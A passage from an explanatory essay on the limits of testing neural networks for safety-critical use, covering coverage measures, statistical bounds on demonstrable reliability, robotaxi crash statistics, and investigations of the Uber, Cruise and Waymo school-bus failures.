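| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.75 | 23.81 | 13.99 | 52.94 |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 10 | 95.0 | 98.75 | 62.35 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.87 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 5.77 | 24.66 | 27.60 |

The same 10,000 pictures of digits can count as complete testing or as almost none, depending on the coverage criterion. DO-178C avoids this problem by requiring 100% coverage of a defined quantity and an explanation of any shortfall. Nobody knows what share of a network's sign-sign pairs can be covered at all, so it is hard to say whether covering 5.77% of them is bad.

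### Do better-covered networks get better tests?

Early support for these measures came from experiments in which adding adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to make the network err) to a test set raised coverage. But adding any inputs tends to raise coverage. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) started with 5,000 ordinary pictures, which gave a *k*-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial pictures raised this to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary ones instead raised it to 64.50%.

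Their main study therefore fixed the size of the test sets. They took nine pairs of dataset and network, covering images, driving and speech, and up to four ways of making adversarial inputs for each, or 29 combinations in all. For each combination they drew 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, with a random share of adversarial inputs in each set, and checked whether sets with a larger share also had higher coverage. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Counting the correlations of at least 0.4, which they call moderate, gives:

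| Measure | Combinations with a correlation of 0.4 or more |
| --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | 0 of 29 |
| *k*-multisection | 1 of 29 |
| Top-*k* | 2 of 29 |
| Boundary | 3 of 29 |
| Strong activation | 5 of 29 |
| Surprise coverage (density) | 13 of 29 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | 5 of 25 |

For *k*-multisection coverage, 45% of the correlations were negative, so a tester who chose the set with the higher coverage would often have picked the one with fewer adversarial inputs. Chen and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of this comparison because it takes too long to compute on large networks, and there is less evidence on it. In Sun's own experiments on ten digit classifiers, tests generated to raise sign-sign coverage covered 87% to 100% of pairs, and 6% to 19% of the test pairs were adversarial. But the generator also minimized the change to each image, which is a good way to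 find adversarial inputs with or without a coverage target.

Density-based surprise did best, with correlations above 0.9 on handwritten digits and on some of the driving tests. It failed on the harder image datasets, where the networks are less accurate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the predicted class: if the network classifies a cat as a dog, the tester compares the picture with the training images of dogs. The measure is also sensitive to the upper limit on surprise, which testers have to set to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as an apple in a test of traffic signs. There is no guide to setting this limit, and lowering it to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs changed one correlation from 0.91 to 0.08 and another from 0.71 to −0.86.

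In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether coverage is useful for generating tests, which a weak correlation doesn't rule out. They added a reward for higher neuron coverage to projected gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes the small pixel changes that most increase a network's error. This made the method worse at producing adversarial inputs, according to Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

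Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison on four datasets and nine networks. The coverage-driven tool DeepHunter found fewer failures than the gradient methods did. They also retrained networks on inputs DeepHunter had generated, using either only those that raised coverage or only those that didn't. The retrained networks did not differ significantly in quality, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inputs are more valuable if they raise coverage.

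### Newer measures

Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023, drops thresholds and sections altogether. For a layer with *m* units it averages the absolute covariances between all pairs of outputs, including each unit with itself:

*NLC* of a layer = (1/*m*²) × Σ |covariance of units *i* and *j*|, summed over all *i* and *j*

The layers' values add up to the total. The idea is that a more varied test set spreads the outputs more widely. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that such a quantity can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set.

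Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If ±5 comes first, the value rises to 25 and then to 62.5, but if ±10 comes first, it stays at 100. Kim and colleagues found that the order could reduce Neural Coverage by up to 10.42% in practice. The measure also has no upper limit, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it may still be useful for guiding a test generator.

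Most of this work used image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on five transformer language models, a type that includes older models such as BERT and GPT-2. To separate error from novelty, they compared inputs that caused mistakes with inputs that contained only random noise. The inputs that caused mistakes added just 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. Using coverage to guide test generation produced 3% to 5% more adversarial inputs (the paper's abstract and introduction give different figures), which may not justify the computing time on a large model.

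### The case for keeping coverage

Defenders of coverage can reasonably object to judging it by the number of errors a test set reveals. A set of 1,000 nearly identical doctored images might reveal 1,000 errors and still be a terrible test set, since it wouldn't test the network at night or in rain. Chen and colleagues attribute their results partly to adversarial inputs lying in the same regions as natural ones, so a measure of which regions the tests have reached can't tell them apart. On this view, the experiments tested coverage on a task it was never meant to perform.

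Natural errors would be a fairer test, and Chen and colleagues also tried test sets without adversarial inputs. No measure reached a correlation of 0.4 with the share of errors, and about three quarters of the correlations were not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random sets of 1,000 inputs contain very similar shares of errors, which left little variation for coverage to correlate with. Even for a network that is wrong 35% of the time, nearly all such sets would have error rates within three or four percentage points of that.

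Coverage does better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues tested 33 configurations and found that coverage tracked the spread of the inputs in 26 of them and the balance between categories in 30. Yuan and colleagues had also ranked test sets by diversity to evaluate Neural Coverage. Kim and colleagues reply that coverage and diversity are different, so a ranking by one is not ground truth for the other. A tester who only wants variety can count the weather conditions and road types in the data, which takes less work and is easier to explain.

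Yang's replication contains perhaps the best argument for the coverage-driven tools. Retraining on the failures found by the gradient methods did not repair those found by DeepHunter, or vice versa. This remained true when the researchers restricted DeepHunter to the kind of pixel changes the gradient methods make. A tool that finds fewer failures may still be worth running if it finds different ones, although Yang's results don't show that coverage causes the difference.

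Usman and colleagues recommend coverage mainly for comparisons, such as choosing between two test sets or finding neurons that developers could remove. Running a neuron once means little, because almost every test runs almost every neuron, so their tool also counts how many tests cover each item. Coverage gave a useful warning for TinyTaxiNet, where 7,386 runway images never turned on about a third of the network's units. Usman and colleagues suspect that these images, which came from a simulator, lacked variety.

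When tests miss a line of conventional code, an engineer can find the cause by tracing the line to its requirements. This doesn't work for a neural network unit that never activates, because the unit cannot be traced to a requirement. A generator can probably produce an image that activates the unit, but someone then has to decide what the correct output is. Sun and colleagues assume that it is the same as for a nearby labelled image, which works only for small changes.

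*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge after eight years of research. A coverage figure can occasionally show that a test set is narrow, but a high figure is little evidence that a network is safe.

### The code around the network

None of this affects the ordinary software in the same product. A pedestrian detector needs code to read the camera, scale the image, detect a failed sensor and determine how to respond to the network's output. That last step might be `if (score > 0.8 and distance < 50) or driver_brakes then brake`. Each condition comes from a written requirement, so MC/DC is as useful here as in the altitude alert.

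The program that runs the network also has an exact requirement, which is to perform the specified arithmetic within a stated tolerance. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, developers train a network on powerful computers and then run it on limited hardware in the aircraft, and differences between the two can introduce subtle discrepancies. Testers can run the same inputs on both and compare the outputs, so they have an oracle even if nobody knows whether the network's answer is right. Coverage can then reveal code that no test has used, such as a special routine for images of an odd width. A manufacturer can achieve 100% MC/DC for all of this software without testing whether the network recognises a man carrying a mattress.

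## How much safety can a test set or a test fleet demonstrate?

Without complete requirements or a useful coverage measure, a tester can still run the network on many inputs and count the failures. Even a test with no failures leaves some doubt, because it may by chance have missed the inputs that cause them. The tester can calculate how much doubt remains, but for the most critical systems, reducing it to an acceptable level takes an impractical amount of testing.

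### A clean test of *n* inputs

Suppose a network fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it will meet in operation, and a tester draws *n* of those inputs at random. The network gets each one right with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester doesn't know *p*, but can find the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

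*p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small

If the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper confidence limit.

If a network makes no errors on 10,000 test images, the tester can claim only that its failure rate is at most 0.03%. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 frames an hour, so that rate still allows about 32 wrong frames an hour. Most of them would do no harm, since the next frame usually corrects the mistake. To show that the network fails on no more than one frame in a million, the tester needs 3 million labelled frames without a failure. Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years for a single copy.

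If the test produces one failure, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

This gives *p* ≈ 4.74/*n*, so one wrong answer in 10,000 raises the limit from 0.03% to 0.047%. The same method works for larger numbers:

| Failures in *n* trials | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to show one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 3.0 million |
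| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 16.96/*n* | 17.0 million |

A network that only just meets the target will nearly always fail a test that allows no failures. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million frames, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million frames without a failure. A network with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance. So the developer needs either a large safety margin or a much longer test that allows some failures.

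### Two warnings from 1993

In their 1993 paper on ordinary software, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

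The two NASA researchers also examined ways to shorten testing time, such as fixing bugs as engineers find them and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target at ten inputs a second, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

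Faster testing helps only when the real system receives inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the target in 16 days. Flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but thinks it unlikely to be practical in every case. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's result. A car's camera network is more like flight controls than a system that receives one input a month.

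Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Several networks trained on the same images probably fail on some of the same inputs too, so if one misses a man carrying a mattress, the others may well miss him.

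Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions,

probability of surviving another *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of surviving another 10 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. The records of a command and control system show diminishing returns from testing. After the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures early, so the bugs that remain cause failures only rarely.

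Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject later writers' frequent claim that the earlier paper set a fixed limit. Cheaper computers have made enormous simulated tests feasible since the earlier paper. Littlewood and Strigini point out that in such tests, doubts about the test oracle and equipment matter more than the number of tests.

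### 275 million miles

For cars, the natural benchmark is the human driver. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial and asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

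This is the 3/*n* limit again. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer, because the fleet has to accumulate enough deaths for a comparison:

| Miles needed to… | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| show a rate no higher than this, with no such event | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
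| estimate this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show a rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that manufacturers cannot demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The error matters little for a car that is 20% better, since about 99 people would die over the 11 billion miles. For a car that is 80% better, the same formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a perfect car needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. Showing that a car is much safer therefore takes far fewer miles than the famous figures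 suggest, but still a great deal of driving.

### Why networks have less to fall back on

Nobody has run the altitude alert for 3 billion hours either. Engineers trust it mainly because they can check its one line of code against the requirement, so testing confirms what they already had good reason to believe.

Without low-level requirements, readable weights or a meaningful coverage figure, the tester of a pedestrian detector has little to rely on except the count of test results. Littlewood and Strigini thought that even conventional practice under DO-178B, including its reviews and coverage analysis, did not justify confidence in a failure rate of one in a billion, and much of that support is unavailable for a neural network.

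### When the count is misleading

The 3/*n* limit holds only under certain conditions, and a test of a neural network can easily violate all of them.

*The samples must be independent.* At 30 frames a second, 10,000 frames are less than six minutes of video. A pedestrian who is visible for four seconds appears in 120 frames, but those frames are closer to one trial than to 120. If the 10,000 frames come from 200 short drives, each with its own weather, street and light, the worst case is that the network gets either every frame of a drive right or every frame wrong. The tester then has only 200 trials, and the limit is 1.5% instead of 0.03%.

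*The labels must be correct.* If annotators mislabel 1% of 10,000 test images, a perfect network will appear to fail 100 times. Somebody can find these errors by re-examining the images where the network and the label disagree. Label errors are dangerous when the network makes the same mistake. If the same annotators label the training and test images and always overlook people half hidden by parked cars, the network can learn to overlook them too and still get a perfect score. Testing on more images labelled the same way won't reveal the problem.

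*The inputs must resemble those in operation.* Distribution shift can make a test result wrong even if the network behaves exactly as it did in the test. Here is a made-up detector:

| Condition | Error rate | Share of test set | Share of actual driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dry daylight | 0.1% | 99% | 90% |
| rain at night | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| **overall error rate** | | **0.15%** | **0.59%** |

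The detector makes about four times as many errors on the road as in the test. Adding images in the same proportions makes the estimated error rate more precise but doesn't close this gap. A developer who knows how often it rains at night can weight the results accordingly, but weighting doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to list or photograph.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that nearly all image test sets have this problem. Developers typically choose some categories and then fill them with whatever images they can find, often through a search engine. Sampling theory gives the expected squared error of the resulting accuracy estimate:

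expected squared error = *ρ*² × (*N* − 1)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *σ*²

Here *N* is the number of possible images, *n* is the number in the test set, and *σ*² is at most ¼. The correlation *ρ* measures whether the images in the set are easier or harder for the network than the rest (strictly, the formula uses the average of *ρ*²). With a correlation of 0.1, a test set containing half of all possible images would typically be off by up to 5 percentage points, which is no better than a random sample of 100 images. They conclude that no dataset will ever be large enough.

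That conclusion goes too far. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves quote a limit of roughly √(*n*/*N*) on the correlation for a small sample. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, the limit is about 0.000003, so a correlation of 0.1 is impossible and the example doesn't show how biased real test sets are. They are right on the more basic point that developers can't measure the bias from the test set itself, and that collecting more images in the same way won't remove it. As evidence that the bias is real, they cite image classifiers that did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had assembled these by the same procedure as the originals.

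Random sampling is possible in some places. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year and test a network on all of them. The result applies to that hospital, provided next year's X-rays are similar. Applying it to the hospital across town also requires assuming that the patients and machines there are similar.

*The network must stay the same.* Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that engineers can gain confidence in the repair only by running the program for a long time afterwards. Strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero each time a network is retrained. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a retrained network every 13 weeks, so that each version drives 52 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles support an upper limit no lower than 5.8 deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate.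 The manufacturer can pool the miles from all versions only by assuming that no update made the car worse.

Developers can also break this condition before release. If they try ten networks on one test set, each with a true failure rate of 3/*n*, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show no failures. They would be wrong to report 3/*n* as a 95% limit for that network, because they used the test set to choose it.

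### Can theory replace some of the testing?

Learning theory offers a different kind of limit, called a generalisation bound. It starts from the error on the training set and adds a margin for the possibility that the network has merely memorised its examples. In one of the simplest versions, if training could have produced any of *H* different networks, then with 95% confidence

true error ≤ training error + √((ln *H* + ln 20) / 2*n*)

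where *n* is now the number of training examples. A small network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2³²˙⁰⁰⁰˙⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln *H* is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the margin is √(22,000,000 / 200,000) ≈ 10.5. The theory therefore guarantees an error rate below 1,050%, which is true of every network ever built. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images.

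Some bounds are tighter, such as those that give more weight to networks with a short description. But the standard ones assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation, so they don't cover distribution shift. For a single fixed network, a held-out test set gives a much tighter bound with far less effort.

A more promising approach is to take into account what engineers knew before the test. Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles a car has driven. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, and prefers to ask how much test driving increases the confidence that existed beforehand.

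It is hard to state that confidence without inventing detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from an expert who makes a single claim with a stated confidence. Many different sets of beliefs would fit such a claim. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

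For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. If the fleet then drives without a death, the least favourable belief puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. After *n* miles,

odds that the car is no worse than human drivers = (0.9/0.1) × *e*^(*n* × (*b* − *a*))

where *b* is the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and *a* is a tenth of it. Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and the fleet reaches them after 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, it takes 300 million.

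So the saving depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini suggest, as a rough guide, that an observer who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all *n* past projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 90% after eight projects. In the example above, the manufacturer would need eight earlier driving systems, developed in the same way, that had all turned out at least ten times safer than human drivers. Requirements, readable code and decades of similar products can support such a belief about conventional software, but the assessor of a neural network may have to guess.

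### What the robotaxis have shown so far

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had logged 271 million miles without a human driver. That is enough driving to estimate how often the more common kinds of crash occur.

In a peer-reviewed paper from Waymo, Kusano and colleagues compared the first 56.7 million of these miles with human benchmarks. According to the company, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than for human drivers over the same distance. The reduction was 82% for crashes that injured cyclists, 82% for those that injured motorcyclists, and 96% for injury crashes at intersections. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

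Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so Waymo's advantage is unlikely to be merely the result of many people driving old cars.

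The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has since made its own comparison, for 2021 to 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that the researchers first had to make the crash data comparable, because companies had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers never report about half of their crashes to the police. Of 736 reported incidents involving automated cars, only 22% would probably have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

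The table combines these results with Waymo's figures to June 2026. The last two rows use counts inferred from Waymo's published percentages, and all the intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's own count:

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| police-reportable crash (IIHS) | 64 | about 203 | 68% (60–76%) |
| crash with an airbag deployment | about 78 | about 435 | 82% (78–86%) |
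| crash with serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

Chance alone can't explain differences of this size, but the choice of baseline is a more serious concern. Jacobs notes that the average human driver includes people who are drunk or tired, and that Waymo drove mostly on city streets rather than highways. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which probably makes Waymo's crashes less severe. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% below the baseline in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

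Small numbers are an even bigger problem for severe crashes in a single city. Waymo estimates that typical human drivers would have been in about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the distance its cars drove in Atlanta. Its cars had none, but human drivers with that average rate would also have had none about 30% of the time.

Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be slightly short of the 275 million miles needed to show a lower rate, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million. Waymo's most severe published category doesn't isolate deaths from serious injuries, and a national rate that includes motorways may be the wrong benchmark for city streets. If the cars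 really are 80% less likely to be in a fatal crash, Waymo could probably show that their death rate is below the national one after about 580 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach that total towards the end of 2027, assuming that all its software versions count as one system.

Other companies can't make this case yet, because they don't have to publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that reports to the federal government. This method can show that a smaller share of automated cars' crashes happen at intersections, but not whether those cars crash less often.

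Even if aircraft manufacturers had a fleet like this, it would not give them enough operating hours. At 25 mph, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours of driving. Even with no failures, that would support an upper limit of one failure per 3.6 million hours, which is nearly 300 times higher than one per billion hours.

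## What have failures in service revealed?

To learn what to fix, engineers need a detailed analysis of individual failures, not just a crash rate. For two crashes involving self-driving cars, investigators have published timelines of what the software did, down to fractions of a second. Recall filings and hospital studies give less detail but cover other kinds of failure.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

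On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a paid operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the events from the car's own records. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing its mind about what she was:

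| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
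| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever it changed the woman's class, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road.

The software's requirements and design also made no allowance for jaywalking, that is, crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one. Yet Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber had trained them for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies as pedestrians.

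Test driving had not revealed this. Uber's cars had driven the same 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if every trip covered the full loop. At the average American death rate, human drivers would have about a 0.6% chance of killing anyone over that distance, so the absence of deaths until then was little evidence of safety.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second and then brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. After that second, hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s².

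Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and they named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's safety culture, because people are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system and Uber had done little to compensate. It had removed the second operator from each car about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing camera.

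Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software controlled the car, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* doesn't say whether the unstable classification came from a neural network. Discarding an object's history and leaving out jaywalking were design decisions that would have been dangerous with any classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. Uber later reversed both. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation can't show how much each change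 contributed.

### A person under the car

Unlike the Uber car, which had an operator inside, the robotaxi in the next case had nobody on board. It belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that California had allowed to run such cars and charge for rides.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The reports lack the independence of an NTSB report, and Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors.

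A woman walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her there, and she ended up in front of the robotaxi. It struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The record identifies one learned component, the machine learning software Cruise used to predict where pedestrians would go. It predicted that the woman would be out of the robotaxi's lane by the time the robotaxi got there, so the robotaxi accelerated while she was still crossing in front of it. She did leave the lane, more than five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, so a tester who scored only the predictions would have marked this one correct. Accelerating was still questionable, because California requires drivers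 to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The software had also predicted paths on which the woman and the other car could collide. It did not respond because it did not check whether the two might hit each other. Nobody had required the robotaxi to slow down when other road users were about to collide beside it. The woman entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking immediately would have avoided hitting her, but the robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later.

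The dragging had a different cause. A collision detection subsystem classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to clear the road. That makes sense after a minor side impact, but with a person under the car it should have stayed still. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found behind the decision to drive on. The software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Remote assistants in Arizona could have told the car to stay put, but it was already moving when they connected.

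Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond faults to functional insufficiencies, where every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. This was therefore at least partly a failure of validation, and more testing against the existing requirements might not have revealed the problem.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars because of a problem with the collision detection subsystem. The company said the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. That description does not establish whether the subsystem was a neural network.

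Cruise also estimated that, without a software update, such an accident might have happened again once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Even at the higher rate, a test fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Asking in a design review what the car should do with somebody underneath it takes almost no effort by comparison, provided that somebody thinks of the question.

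### The stopped school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. Waymo explained the cause to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. It did not cause this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking it. The rule against blocking the bus then overrode the rule to stop for it, and the car moved off to make room.

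This is an interface fault. The new predictor may well have been more accurate than the old one, and the older feature was unchanged. An engineer who tested each separately could have approved both. It's unclear from the filing whether the predictor was a neural network, and the fault could arise just as easily from a change to ordinary code.

The correct behaviour in this case was easy to specify, unlike the definition of a pedestrian. "Remain stationary while the red lights are flashing" is nearly as exact as ALT-12, and a tester can check it by simulating the same bus-stop scenario before and after every release. It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo had such a test. If it did, the test must have missed the conditions that triggered the fault.

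Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when its monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour. No collisions occurred, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem.

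The update may not have solved the problem. Good Morning America reported that school officials in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the school year began in August. At least three of these cases came after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

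Another incident followed in Austin on 12 January 2026, and NTSB investigators are examining it along with the earlier ones. They have not yet determined a probable cause. The later incidents could have come from the same fault in circumstances the fix didn't cover, or from a different fault with the same visible result.

### X-rays from another hospital

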